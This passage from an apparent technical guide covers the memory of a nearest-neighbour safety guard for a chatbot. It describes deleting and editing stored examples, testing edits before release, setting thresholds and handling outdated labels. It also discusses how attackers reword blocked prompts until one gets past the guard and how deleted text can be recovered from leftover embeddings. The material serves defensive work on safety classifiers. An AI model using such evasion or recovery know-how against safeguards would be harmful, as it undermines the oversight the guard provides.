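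The model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of tests with the search off. With the search on, it did so in 0.7% of tests on its original database and 13.6% of tests on small databases to which Raeesi and Roed had added paraphrases. For example, they deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States. The search then found another entry giving it as the seat of government of the "Government of United States", and the model still answered correctly.

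The 13.6% is worse than it looks, because the model had answered only about 33% of those questions correctly before the deletion. But Raeesi and Roed chose the paraphrases to provoke this problem. Their system also returned the nearest entry even when its similarity was below the usual threshold. A system that returned nothing in such cases might reveal fewer deleted facts. A k-NN guard can't return nothing, because it always fetches five neighbours.

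When the company deletes an example, the text most likely to remain is in the variants it made when it added examples. If somebody asks it to remove a prompt, five copies with different bank names would still contain nearly the same text. Raeesi and Roed suggest deleting everything within a set distance of the target. In a guard, this would also delete the harmless look-alikes that keep it from flagging novelists' prompts, so a person should read the nearby entries and decide which to remove.

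### Removing a capability

Deleting every stored example of a class stops a k-NN classifier from returning that label, because the class no longer gets any votes. The encoder still places members of the class near one another, though, so adding a few new examples would restore much of the classifier's ability to recognize it.

A language model may be able to infer a deleted fact from others it still has. Raeesi and Roed tested only single facts, so their low rates don't rule this out. If a developer deletes poison-making instructions from a model's memory, the model's general knowledge of chemistry stays in its weights, and a user who finds the instructions elsewhere can paste them into the prompt. To remove the capability, the developer would have to change the weights or leave the relevant material out of training.

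### Copies and by-products

Many systems compute something from their stored examples, and the result can outlast the example. In memory-modular classification, a deleted picture still affects its class's average until somebody recalculates the average. In LiSA, a rule written from a user's report may repeat private details from the report, which still counts towards the rule's confidence after it is deleted. Class-RAG's explanations can also describe the prompts they came with. A system that saves its answers to common queries will keep giving the old answers until somebody clears them.

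Deletion is harder in GRACE, which sometimes covers a new error by enlarging an old entry's radius. The new error then has no entry of its own, so an operator who later wanted to remove it would have to rebuild the memory from the other errors.

### Entries that an index hides but keeps

If the memory is small, the system can delete a row from its table without disturbing the others. Large memories often use a graph index such as HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which links each stored embedding to several nearby ones. A search repeatedly moves to the linked embedding closest to the query, and stops when it can't get any closer. Deleting an embedding breaks the routes that pass through it. Repairing them is slow because each embedding stores only its outgoing links, so the index has no list of the embeddings that link to the deleted one.

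HNSW has no built-in deletion procedure, as *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) explains. Operators usually mark an entry as deleted, leave it out of the results and periodically rebuild the index.

An embedding can stay on disk for some time after a database deletes it. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored 5,000 Wikipedia articles in the database ChromaDB and deleted 500. The database stopped returning them, but its files still held all 500 embeddings. The researchers then used a network that turns embeddings back into text on 98 deleted biographical records. They recovered 25.5% of the people's names and 46.4% of the places, although the rest of the wording was rough. Deleting a text but keeping its embedding therefore doesn't honour a request for removal.

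Rebuilding the index doesn't affect earlier copies. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key. When they did this, their attack recovered nothing. This protects a backup only if it holds the encrypted embeddings and no copy of the key survives. The deleted entry also keeps its links, so the index still needs repair.

Marked entries can also affect searches for other examples. *ANNLib* (2026) removed entries in batches of 10% and found that marking alone significantly reduced recall, the share of the true nearest neighbours that a search finds. Repairing the links restored recall to about the level of a full rebuild. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors*, however, reports that marking keeps recall high but slows searches. The difference probably comes from how the search treats marked entries. If it considers a fixed number of candidates, marked entries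 take up some of the places, as Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *MERIT*, whereas a search that continues past them finds the right neighbours but takes longer.

Some repairs work much better than others. Wu and colleagues deleted half of Gist1M, a standard test collection. After an older repair method, searches could reach only 91.68% of the remaining entries, and recall was 0.890. Their own method raised reachability to 97.90% and recall to 0.972. On another collection, Sift1M, the older method's recall fell only from 0.996 to 0.988, so operators need to measure the loss on their own memory.

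Deleting one example can hide another, because an entry becomes unreachable when it loses its last incoming link. In *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates*, Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) repeatedly deleted 5% of a collection and put it back. After about 3,000 rounds, searches could no longer reach 3% to 4% of the entries, and recall had fallen by about 3%. More thorough searching didn't help, because no route led to the missing entries. In a guard, an unreachable entry could be a harmful prompt that the company had added to correct an earlier error. It would still appear in a list of stored examples but would no longer affect the guard's decisions.

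A company with a few thousand prompts can avoid these problems by comparing each query with every row, as the visual memory did with ImageNet. The argument for exact unlearning also holds in that case, but it can fail with a graph index, because the remaining links may depend on deleted entries.

### Verifying a deletion

The three conditions that Raeesi and Roed compared are a good basis for checking a deletion, but a full check also has to cover the training data, by-products and stored files.

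1. Check the training records. If developers trained the encoder or another part of the system on the example, deleting the entry won't remove its influence on those weights. The company would have to retrain that part without the example.
2. Prepare test queries, including the example itself, several rewordings and some nearby queries. Record the answers and the retrieved neighbours while the memory is intact.
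3. Delete the example and search for near-duplicates, using its embedding. After a person has decided which of those to delete, recalculate any averages, rules and explanations based on them, clear saved answers and rebuild the index.
4. Run the queries again with the search on. If the system can answer without its memory, run them with the search off too. A deleted answer that appears with the search off came from the weights or a lucky guess. If it appears only with the search on, the retrieved neighbours will usually show which entry supplied it.
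5. For a voting guard, build a second memory from the original records without the deleted examples, and compare the two. With exact search, they should return the same neighbours and the same answer for every query.
6. If the memory uses a graph index, search for each remaining entry with its own embedding. Any entry that doesn't come back may be unreachable.
7. Check the database files and backups for the deleted embeddings. Keep a list of the deleted entries' identification numbers, so that anyone who restores an old backup can delete them again before using it.
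8. Delete the test queries and their logs, which contain copies of the example.

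## Testing a change to the memory before release

The company has prepared a repair for its guard, consisting of two unsafe versions of the request for a fake bank message and a similar but harmless request. Before releasing it, the company should check that the guard blocks the prompt that caused the complaint, that it blocks rewordings and related requests, and that its other decisions stay the same. Researchers in model editing, the field that studies targeted corrections to trained models, call these properties reliability, generalisation and locality.

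### How to measure an edit

*WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for each. An operator makes T edits, which change the system from f₀ to f_T. Edit t has a reported input xₜ, a correct answer yₜ, a rewording x′ₜ of the reported input, and an unrelated input uₜ.

- Reliability = (1/T) · Σ 1[f_T(xₜ) = yₜ]
- Generalisation = (1/T) · Σ 1[f_T(x′ₜ) = yₜ]
- Locality = (1/T) · Σ 1[f_T(uₜ) = f₀(uₜ)]

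The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so each measure is a share between 0 and 1. All three use the system after the last edit, so an early correction that a later one has undone counts as a failure. This could easily happen in the company's guard, where a new example can push an older one out of the five that vote.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) also measures portability, the share of correct answers to questions that depend on the edited fact. GRACE does badly on this measure by design. Hartvigsen and colleagues explain that correcting a model's answer about the latest US pandemic from swine flu to COVID doesn't change its answer about the second-to-last pandemic. For the guard, a comparable test would be a request for the fake login page that the bank message links to.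 Nearest-neighbour voting can't infer that this is harmful too, so the request may need its own example.

Locality is the share of out-of-scope answers that stay the same after an edit, whether or not they were right. Mitchell and colleagues report the share that changed, which they call drawdown. Hartvigsen and colleagues measure accuracy on the model's original test data. If an edit corrects 40 answers and spoils 40 others in a test of 10,000 prompts, accuracy stays the same but drawdown is 0.8%. The operator should look at the 40 spoiled answers, which neither figure reports separately.

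Another problem with comparing an edited model's answers with an answer key is that a model can score poorly even before it is edited. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before any edit, matched the key on only about 33% of 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, a standard collection of factual questions.

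Liu and colleagues recommend measuring how much an edit changes the model's output probabilities. Their baseline is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ p·ln(p/q), where p is a label's probability before the edit, q is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all labels. Suppose an edit raises a harmless prompt's probability of being unsafe from 0.10 to 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard still allows the prompt, so locality is perfect, but D is 0.29. A rise to only 0.12 would give a D of 0.002. Prompts with a large D might cross the threshold after the next edit. In a pure vote, D becomes infinite when a label loses its last neighbour, so the change in the voting margin is more useful there.

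### SERAC's results

SERAC overrides the original model when a query falls within the scope of a stored example. Mitchell and colleagues tested it on four tasks, applying ten edits at once in three of them and five in the dialogue task. Edit success is the share of in-scope inputs that the edited system gets right, so it combines reliability with generalisation.

| Task | Original model | Edit success | Drawdown |
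|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, reworded | T5-large | 0.986 | 0.009 |
| The same, with implied facts and close look-alikes | T5-large | 0.913 | 0.028 |
| Fact-checking | BERT-base | 0.877 | 0.051 |
| Changing a chatbot's attitude to a topic | BlenderBot, 90 million weights | 0.991 | 0 |

(The dialogue scores use formulas based on the probabilities of whole replies, so they aren't comparable with the others.)

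"Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale" compares SERAC with several methods, including one that works much like a nearest-neighbour guard. That method returns the stored answer for any query within a fixed distance of a stored example. It scored 0.944 on reworded questions but 0.515 when the test included implied facts, whose correct answers differ from the stored one.

SERAC's performance barely declined as the number of edits rose to 75. With 75 edits, two methods that change a model's weights altered more out-of-scope answers than they corrected in-scope ones.

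In the fact-checking task, the scope classifier correctly left alone 99.3% of claims on other subjects, but only 70.6% of claims closely related to a stored example. Anyone who had tested it only on random claims would have expected an error rate below 1%, but the rate on closely related claims was 29%. A scope classifier that compares embeddings did worse, with a drawdown of 0.247 on fact-checking, against 0.074 to 0.096 for classifiers that read the query and the stored example together. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that an embedding can't reliably separate a claim of 105,000 deaths from a claim of 111,000. The company's guard also compares embeddings, so it will probably struggle when a small detail makes a request harmful.

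### GRACE's results, and the criticism of them

GRACE replaces a layer's output with a stored value when a query is close to a past error. Hartvigsen and colleagues tested it with many edits, applied one after another.

| Task | Model | Edits | Score on corrected inputs | Score on original test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (F1) | T5, 60 million weights | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.72 before, 0.69 after |
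| Topics of court documents (accuracy) | BERT | 381 | 0.82 | 0.99 before, 0.81 after |
| False sentences in biographies (perplexity, lower is better) | GPT2-XL | 1,392 | 7.14 | 15.98 before, 15.84 after |

Of the methods compared, GRACE best balanced the two scores, but a good average is compatible with serious damage on some documents. After the edits, the classifier got about one in five of the older court documents wrong, up from one in a hundred. The rules for assigning topics had changed over the decades, so similar documents sometimes needed different labels.

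In a longer test, Hartvigsen and colleagues used GRACE to make 3,000 edits to the T5 model and tracked its accuracy on rewordings it had never stored. Accuracy rose steadily as the edits accumulated, especially when they edited a middle layer and started with larger radii. They concluded that GRACE does more than memorise the edits.

Wang and colleagues found the opposite with larger models. These are GRACE's scores on ZsRE with LLaMA-2-7B:

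| Edits | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

The unedited model had already scored 0.36 on these questions, so even the best generalisation score may not reflect any improvement. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor generalisation to the radii. When two nearby errors need different answers, GRACE shrinks both spheres, and after many such conflicts the spheres are too small to contain a rewording. Starting radii from 1 to 500 all gave the same result. The shrinking explains why rewordings don't benefit from the edits, but it doesn't fully explain scores below 0.36, because a query outside every sphere gets the original model's answer. Some rewordings may have landed in the sphere of a different correction.

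The two sets of results are compatible. GRACE compares activations inside the model. In models such as LLaMA, it uses the activation of the last word or word fragment, which Wang and colleagues argue is a poor guide to meaning. They note that GRACE generalises better in T5's encoder. *Model Editing for LLMs4Code* (2024) supports this explanation with measurements from CodeLlama, a model that writes programs. The distances from a corrected request to its rewordings overlapped with the distances to unrelated requests, so no single radius could separate the two groups. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (2024) reports that GRACE needs several rewordings of each correction in its memory to generalise. In one test, 300 edits took up 1,682 entries, and some edits were lost as overlapping spheres shrank.

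The best later evidence for GRACE comes from programming. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) found that GRACE was the only method to keep meaningful pass rates on all three models after successive edits. In generalisation tests, 39% to 48% of its first attempts at a program worked. The pass rate of a variant called A-GRACE fell to almost zero on two of the models.

The company can make the CodeLlama measurement itself by comparing each new unsafe example's distances to rewordings of the attack with its distances to harmless look-alikes. If the two ranges overlap heavily, the encoder is probably the cause, and storing more copies of the attack will also block more harmless prompts.

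### Tests under realistic conditions

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether editing methods work as well in ordinary use as their published scores suggest. They built QAEdit, a collection of 19,249 questions from three established datasets, and used six editing methods to correct each model's wrong answers. The edited versions of Llama-2-7b-chat answered 38.5% of these questions correctly on average, while earlier studies had reported about 96%. GRACE, one of the six methods, scored 0.983 under the usual test and 0.012 under a test closer to ordinary use.

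The usual test helps the model in several ways. It feeds in the correct answer word by word as the model responds, so an early mistake can't derail the rest, and it cuts off the response at the length of the correct answer. It also asks the question exactly as the edit did, without the instructions that normally come before a question. Yang and colleagues removed these aids separately with Llama-3-8B, and GRACE's score fell as follows:

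| Conditions | GRACE's success |
|---|---|
| Question alone, correct words fed in | 0.998 |
| Question alone, model writes its own answer, cut to the correct length | 0.992 |
| Question alone, model decides when to stop | 0.301 |
| Question after instructions, model decides when to stop | 0.000 |

Much of the loss came from models that gave the right answer and then kept writing, adding repetition or errors. A guard that returns one label wouldn't have this problem, but the instructions could still affect it because any extra text changes the embedding. The company should therefore send test prompts through the whole production system, including any text the system normally adds.

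After 1,000 edits in sequence, GRACE left every tested unrelated answer unchanged but got only about 2% of the corrected questions right. A form of fine-tuning got 40.5% right but preserved at most about 20% of the unrelated answers. Later tests therefore support GRACE's locality but not its success at correcting errors, at least in larger language models. Yang and colleagues didn't test SERAC. Wang and colleagues tested DEFER, a simplified imitation that lacks SERAC's advance training on sample edits. DEFER's reliability fell from 0.68 after one edit to 0.03 after 1,000. SERAC's own scores haven't been challenged, but they come from small models and at most 75 edits.

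Methods that change weights have also done badly in recent tests. Ren and colleagues found that these methods consistently damaged the model's other abilities, and that a simple system for retrieving the new facts as text beat all of them under every condition tested. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models on negated questions and found that they had mostly learned a shortcut to the new answer. A guard could similarly miss the negation in a request for advice on how *not* to fall for a fake bank message, so negated prompts belong among the harmless look-alikes.

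### Testing on a copy of the memory

These papers measure editing methods, but a company also needs a routine for releasing individual edits. The routine below, adapted from ordinary software practice, starts with a copy of the production guard. The copy includes the same index because an approximate search may fail to find a new entry.

The company needs a regression set, a fixed collection of prompts with carefully checked labels that it runs before every release. The set should include ordinary traffic and every error the company has corrected before. None of these prompts may be in the memory, since a stored prompt would retrieve itself at distance 0 and could pass even if similar prompts would fail. The set should not change during a release, so that nobody can remove a failing prompt to get an edit approved. If the policy changes, the company can issue a new version of the set and test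 both the old and new memories on it.

For each edit, the company adds rewordings of the attack and harmless look-alikes to the test set. Someone who didn't write the stored examples should write these, because one person's variants tend to resemble one another. The company should score each type of disguise separately, because an average would hide a weakness such as Class-RAG's trouble with inserted punctuation.

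The company then runs both memories on every prompt and counts the answers that changed from right to wrong. A person should read each of these answers, since missing one bomb-making request matters more than misjudging ten borderline jokes. For a voting guard, the neighbours show which edited example caused each change.

Testing a few hundred harmless prompts can reveal a bad edit, but it can't rule out a rare problem. If none of n randomly chosen harmless prompts is newly blocked, the true rate of new blocks could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. So a test of 1,000 prompts with no new blocks is compatible with a rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

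### A shadow run on live traffic

The company can measure small rates by running the new memory in the background. The old guard continues to make the decisions, while the new one receives the same prompts and only records what it would have done. Voting keeps the extra computation small because both versions can use the same embedding, and with exact search an added example can affect a decision only if it is among the query's five nearest neighbours. Reviewers need to read only a sample of the prompts on which the two versions disagree.

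Suppose, with invented numbers, that the repair catches 90 of 100 test variants, all of which the old guard missed. The shadow run shows that it would also block an extra 0.2% of the company's million daily harmless requests, adding 2,000 false alarms a day. If every blocked user appealed and each appeal took two minutes to review, the company would need about 67 hours of work a day, or more than eight full-time reviewers.

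Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on how common the attack is. If attackers make 500 attempts a day and the test variants are representative, the repair stops 450 of them and causes 4.4 false alarms per attack stopped. With 50 attempts a day, it causes 44 false alarms per attack stopped.

The 90% figure is less reassuring against an attacker who keeps trying. If each new rewording independently has a 10% chance of getting through, the attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within seven tries, and can then reuse the wording that worked.

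### Choosing the threshold

The guard blocks a prompt when "unsafe" has more than half of the voting weight. With both new examples as its nearest neighbours, the attack has 71%. The novelist's harmless request, before the company stored a look-alike to protect it, had 57%. A threshold of 60% would separate them. Suppose the shadow run gives these results, again invented, with 500 attacks a day:

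| Threshold | Attacks stopped | Attacks missed | New false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 2,000 |
| 60% | 420 | 80 | 500 |
| 70% | 325 | 175 | 100 |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 60% lets through 30 more attacks and avoids 1,500 false alarms, or 50 for each additional missed attack. Raising it to 70% avoids only about four more false alarms for each additional missed attack. If the company considers a missed attack as bad as 20 false alarms, 60% is the best of the three thresholds. It would prefer 50% only if it considered a missed attack worse than 50 false alarms.

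Raising the threshold affects every prompt, though, so the guard may miss older attacks that it used to block with 55% of the vote. The company has to run the regression set again at the new threshold. It could instead keep the threshold at 50% and send prompts between 50% and 60% to a slower model or a person. This repair would add about 1,500 harmless prompts and 30 attacks a day to that review. Five neighbours can produce only 32 patterns of votes, so small adjustments to the threshold often have no effect.

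### Staged release and rollback

Once the company is satisfied with the shadow run, it can use the new memory for 1% of accounts, then 10%, then all of them. It should assign whole accounts rather than individual requests to the new memory. Otherwise an attacker could resend a blocked prompt until it reached the old memory.

The company should decide in advance what would make it stop the release. At the 60% threshold, it expects 0.05% extra false alarms, or about five a day among the 10,000 harmless requests in the first stage. If reviewers find 20 a day, the shadow run probably missed something. During a serious attack, the company might skip the early stages if it can reverse the change quickly.

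To be able to undo a change, the company needs numbered versions of the memory. Each version should record the stored examples with their labels and embeddings, the encoder, the index, k, the voting rule and the threshold, because a change to any of them can alter the decisions. If the previous version stays loaded, the company can roll back by redirecting traffic to it. If the company restores an older version, it also has to repeat any deletions made since that version was saved.

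If only one edit in a release is bad, a company using a voting guard with exact search can reverse that edit and keep the rest, because the guard's decisions depend on which examples are in the memory, regardless of the order they arrived in. Order doesn't matter in SERAC either, as Mitchell and colleagues note. Hartvigsen and colleagues count easy reversal among GRACE's advantages because its entries are separate from the model's weights. But a GRACE edit can also shrink the radius of an older entry, and deleting the new entry doesn't restore the old radius. An operator of GRACE would do better to restore a complete earlier version and repeat the good edits.

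## Dealing with outdated and contradictory examples

Even if the company tests every release, its memory will become less accurate over time because the world and the company's rules change. A stale example is one whose label used to be right and no longer is. When the company decided to allow questions about picking locks, every stored lock-picking question labelled "unsafe" went stale at once.

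Two examples contradict each other if they contain the same request in the same circumstances but have different labels. One of them may be outdated, or somebody may have mislabelled it from the start. Other pairs only look contradictory. Suppose the chatbot serves both a hospital pharmacy and a homework app for teenagers, and each has a stored example with the question of how many sleeping pills make an overdose, labelled "safe" for the pharmacy and "unsafe" for the app. Both labels are right, but the examples seem to conflict because neither records where the question came from.

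Deleting either entry would cause errors in one of the two products. The company should instead record which product each entry applies to and search only the entries for that product. Chen and colleagues suggested a similar approach, with a separate memory for each application. Sometimes the system can't observe the condition that matters, such as the user's age. Then no label is right for everybody, and the company has to accept the less harmful mistake or send the query to a person.

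An example can be outdated without contradicting any other entry. If nobody has stored a lock-picking question since the policy changed, the old entries all agree with one another, and a search for conflicting labels won't find them.

### Why similarity search can't tell old from new

The guard computes each entry's embedding from the text of the prompt, without the label or the date. Two copies of the same prompt are therefore the same distance from every query, even if one was labelled "unsafe" in 2024 and the other "safe" in 2026. If all votes count equally, the two cancel out. Under rank voting, if they are the two nearest neighbours, one gets a weight of 0.50 and the other 0.33. The order of the rows in the table may decide which one gets the larger weight.

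A stored prompt's distance from a query depends on its wording, not on the age of its label. Suppose the company adds two lock-picking questions labelled "safe" and forgets to relabel the old "unsafe" ones. If the two new entries are the nearest to a query and the next three are old, "safe" wins by 0.83 to 0.62. If the new entries come second and fourth, "unsafe" wins by 0.92 to 0.53. The answer will therefore depend on how a user words the question.

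*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often a search returns the old version of a fact. The benchmark has 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as an athlete's team or a politician's office, taken from the public database Wikidata. Murshed stored each version as a sentence, with its year in a separate field, and asked for the current value. For example, the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for Bora-Hansgrohe and later for TotalEnergies. A question about his current team names Sagan but neither team, so it matches both sentences about equally well. Across 468 test facts, similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of the questions and the current version first for 46.4%.

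### When a language model sees both versions

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model picks the newer version when it receives both. They used 455 numbered statements, in which a higher-numbered statement replaces any earlier one that conflicts with it. Of their 100 questions, 74 had both an outdated answer and a current one. They retrieved statements with BM25, a standard method that matches words, and gave them to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

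With 64 tokens (words or word fragments) of retrieved text, or about four statements, the model answered 25.7% of the 74 questions correctly. With 512 tokens, or about 34 statements, it answered 12.2% correctly. The retrieved text always included both the current statement and the outdated one, even at 64 tokens, so the drop in accuracy came from adding other statements. When the model saw only the current statement, it answered 95.9% correctly. That test used a different prompt, and the researchers used the correct answers to select the statements, so its result isn't strictly comparable with the other two.

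A second experiment kept the prompt and the number of statements the same. Each question came with the current statement and three unrelated ones, and both models answered all 74 correctly. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated one. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell to 33 out of 74, and the larger Qwen3-14B's fell to 65. All 50 errors were outdated answers, although the prompt explained that higher numbers replace lower ones.

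The outdated answers had an advantage because the updates in this test are deliberately false. One attributes *The Marriage of Figaro* to Thomas Kyd, while the earlier statement correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais. The models may therefore have favored answers they learned in training, and Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this from the effect of the statements' age. Class-RAG, which follows "safe" examples poorly, may have a similar bias, so stale "unsafe" entries could mislead it more than stale "safe" ones.

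Murshed used real facts to test whether better ranking solves the problem. Each system passed its top five search results to a language model, either Qwen2.5-14B or GLM-4.6.

| System | Current version ranked first | Qwen correct | GLM correct | Qwen correct, with years shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything, ranks by similarity | 46.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% |
| Keeps everything, then sorts the top results by date | 92.5% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% |
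| Keeps everything, looks up the name and sorts by date | 98.9% | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% |
| Overwrites old versions, looks up the name and sorts by date | 98.9% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% |

Sorting by date doubled the share of questions for which the search ranked the current version first, but Qwen's answers got much worse. The ranking score is misleading because it counts only the top result. The last two systems returned the same top result for all 468 questions and differed only in the other four results, which included outdated versions if the system had kept them. Qwen did 65.6 percentage points worse when the results included those versions, and GLM did 29.5 points worse.

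The order of the results also mattered. When Murshed reversed it, sorting by date raised Qwen's accuracy by 13.9 points instead of lowering it by 22.9. Qwen may have taken the last statement to be the newest. Showing the year beside each statement removed most of the problem and takes almost no extra work. An operator who tries any of these changes should measure the final answers as well as the search results.

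### Changes that nobody announces

In both of those tests, the old and new statements are plainly about the same thing. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies changes that a system has to infer. In one example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but an assistant shouldn't plan a bicycle commute for the coming week.

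The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, each hidden in a long conversation history and followed by three queries. One is a direct question about whether the old information still holds, one wrongly assumes that it does, and one is an ordinary request whose answer depends on the change. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. When the new information concerned the same matter as the old, such as a change of address, the model recognised the change in 92% of direct questions but rejected the false assumption in only 30% of the queries that made it. When the change affected something else, as the broken leg affected the commute, the figures were 69% and 14%.

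Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, a memory system for language models. It retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the direct questions but still got 56.1% of those wrong. When queries assumed the old information was true, it failed 99.0% of the time even after retrieving the new information. Much of the problem arose when LightMem stored the new information. The old entry was among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem classified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

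A guard's labels can become outdated in the same indirect way. Suppose reviewers labelled questions about growing cannabis "unsafe" because it was illegal, and the country then legalises it. Stored questions about buying seeds or hiding the smell from a landlord may also need new labels, though the new law mentions neither. A search for prompts similar to the text of the law could miss these questions, but if the reviewers recorded which rule they applied to each entry, a search for everything labelled under the old drug rule would find them.

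### How far this applies to a classifier

All three benchmarks test facts in the memories of language-model agents, not labelled examples in a classifier, so their percentages can't predict a guard's error rate.

The problem with search does carry over, because it follows from how embeddings work. It is even worse for labels, because two identical prompts with different labels have the same embedding, while two versions of a fact differ by at least a team's name, which changes the embedding somewhat.

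The findings about how language models answer matter most for guards such as Class-RAG. Class-RAG always retrieves two safe examples and two unsafe ones, so its model will often receive a stale example alongside a current one. But Chen and colleagues fine-tuned that model on mixed sets of examples, which may make it less easily misled than the models in these tests. In a pure vote, a stale entry only adds its weight to the wrong label, so the company can calculate its effect on the result.

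Facts are also easier to update automatically than a guard's labels. An athlete usually has one current team, and the athlete's name shows which statements may conflict. A guard's prompts have no such identifier, and two requests can share nearly all their words but need different labels. Automatic replacement is therefore riskier for a guard than these tests suggest.

### Overwriting an old example

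Overwriting replaces the old entry when a new one about the same thing arrives. In StaleBench, a system that matched exact names ranked the current version first for 97.2% of questions. It left no outdated versions alongside current ones in the top five results and reduced the memory from 995 entries to 467.

The difficulty is recognising that two entries are about the same thing. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard, exact matching fell from 97.2% to 16.9%, and matching by similarity, which many memory systems use, fell from 85.9% to 51.3%.

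Similarity matching would be dangerous in a guard, because harmless look-alikes are meant to lie close to attacks. Storing the novelist's harmless request could overwrite the request for a fake bank message. Murshed found a comparable fault in a reimplementation of ERASE, a method in which a language model keeps, rewrites or deletes each of the five entries nearest a new statement. With a smaller model, ERASE deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention. The search results no longer contained any version of 13.3% of the facts tested.

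Overwriting also makes sense only if just one version can be right. Overwriting the label for the question about sleeping pills would leave both the hospital and the homework app with whichever label somebody stored last.

### Marking an example as invalid

A safer option is to mark the old entry as invalid, exclude it from the search and keep it on file. Reviewers can then undo a mistaken match and see why the guard blocked a past prompt. Marking an entry as invalid doesn't satisfy a request to delete personal data, since the text is still stored.

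Marking an outdated example as invalid doesn't help if the search returns it anyway. Graphiti, a memory system that Murshed tested, correctly invalidated 157 of 179 superseded facts, but its default search still returned them and ranked the current version first for only 34.7% of questions. When Murshed changed the search to rank valid entries first, the figure rose to 83.3%. A voting guard has to exclude invalid entries before it picks the five neighbours that vote, because removing them afterwards would leave fewer than five votes.

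CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, also marks old information that is doubtful but has not been replaced. This would suit a guard whose company has suspended an old rule without agreeing on a new one. The guard could send queries near the marked entries to a person until the company agrees on a replacement. With GPT-4o-mini as its language model, CUPMem scored 68.0% on STALE, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o-mini alone. It scored much lower on ordinary requests, at 32% for changes to the same matter and 43% for indirect ones.

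### Using dates

Dates can affect the ranking in two ways. A system can retrieve the most similar entries and sort them by date, or it can add a bonus for recency to each entry's similarity:

score = similarity + λ·d^age

Here λ sets the size of the bonus, and d, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly it shrinks with age. Suppose λ is 0.2, d is 0.5 and age is in years. A new entry with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.80 + 0.2 = 1.00. A three-year-old entry with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.5³ = 0.925, so the new entry ranks first even though it is less similar.

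Favoring newer entries is a poor choice for most of a guard's memory. A request for bomb-making instructions stored three years ago is just as harmful today, and a newer entry on another subject shouldn't outrank it. The date a person last checked a label against current policy is more useful than the storage date, especially for deciding which entries to check next.

Sorting by date also works less well for facts that change repeatedly. Murshed got the best results on the tuning data by sorting only the top two search results. This worked for 96.7% of facts with two versions but only 53.3% of those with three or more, because the newest version was often not among those two results.

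Overwriting usually keeps the version that arrived last, while sorting relies on the recorded dates. Murshed shuffled the arrival order and the recorded dates separately and measured how often the current version still came first.

| Method | Correct dates and order | Dates shuffled | Order of arrival shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity alone | 46.4% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Sort by date | 92.5% | 48.4% | 92.5% |
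| Overwrite with the latest arrival | 97.2% | 97.2% | 47.2% |
| Overwrite only if the new date is later | 97.2% | 48.8% | 97.2% |

A milder version of the arrival problem could easily occur in a company. When 10% of the facts had an old report that arrived after the new one, ordinary overwriting fell from 97.2% to 87.5%. Only the outdated version of those facts remained, so no contradiction revealed the mistake. A reviewer working through last year's backlog could cause the same problem in a guard by replacing current labels with old ones. To prevent this, the company can record which policy version each label follows and refuse to replace a label with one from an earlier version.

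### Letting examples expire

An expiry rule removes every entry after a fixed time, so nobody has to detect a conflict. But with a one-year limit, an entry whose label goes out of date at a random moment during that year stays active for another six months on average. The rule also removes old examples that are still correct, including examples of rare attacks that the company may not be able to replace.

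Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, compared several rules for which statements to keep, using the type of numbered facts that Poikarayil and colleagues used. Keeping only a recent window of statements gave 58.0% correct answers, keeping everything gave 58.3%, and replacing each old fact with the new one gave 89.0%. Deleting entries after a set period makes sense for personal data that a company shouldn't hold indefinitely. Other entries should be reviewed at the end of the period rather than deleted.

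### Counting evidence for and against an entry

Often nobody announces that a label is out of date, but reviewers keep disagreeing with it. Memory pruning, which Geirhos and colleagues used to find bad examples, counted an entry's wrong decisions but not its right ones. Zhou and colleagues count both in their system, TEPA.

Each TEPA entry has a key (what it is about), a value (its current answer) and two counts. The support count s rises when new evidence under the same key agrees with the value, and the conflict count f rises when it disagrees. The system estimates how likely the entry is to be valid as

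q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA revokes an entry if its q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if there are at least three outcomes under the key and the share of recent ones that support the entry is below 0.34. A revoked entry stays in an archive but no longer affects answers. A new value becomes a candidate after three supporting observations and becomes active if its q is at least 0.6.

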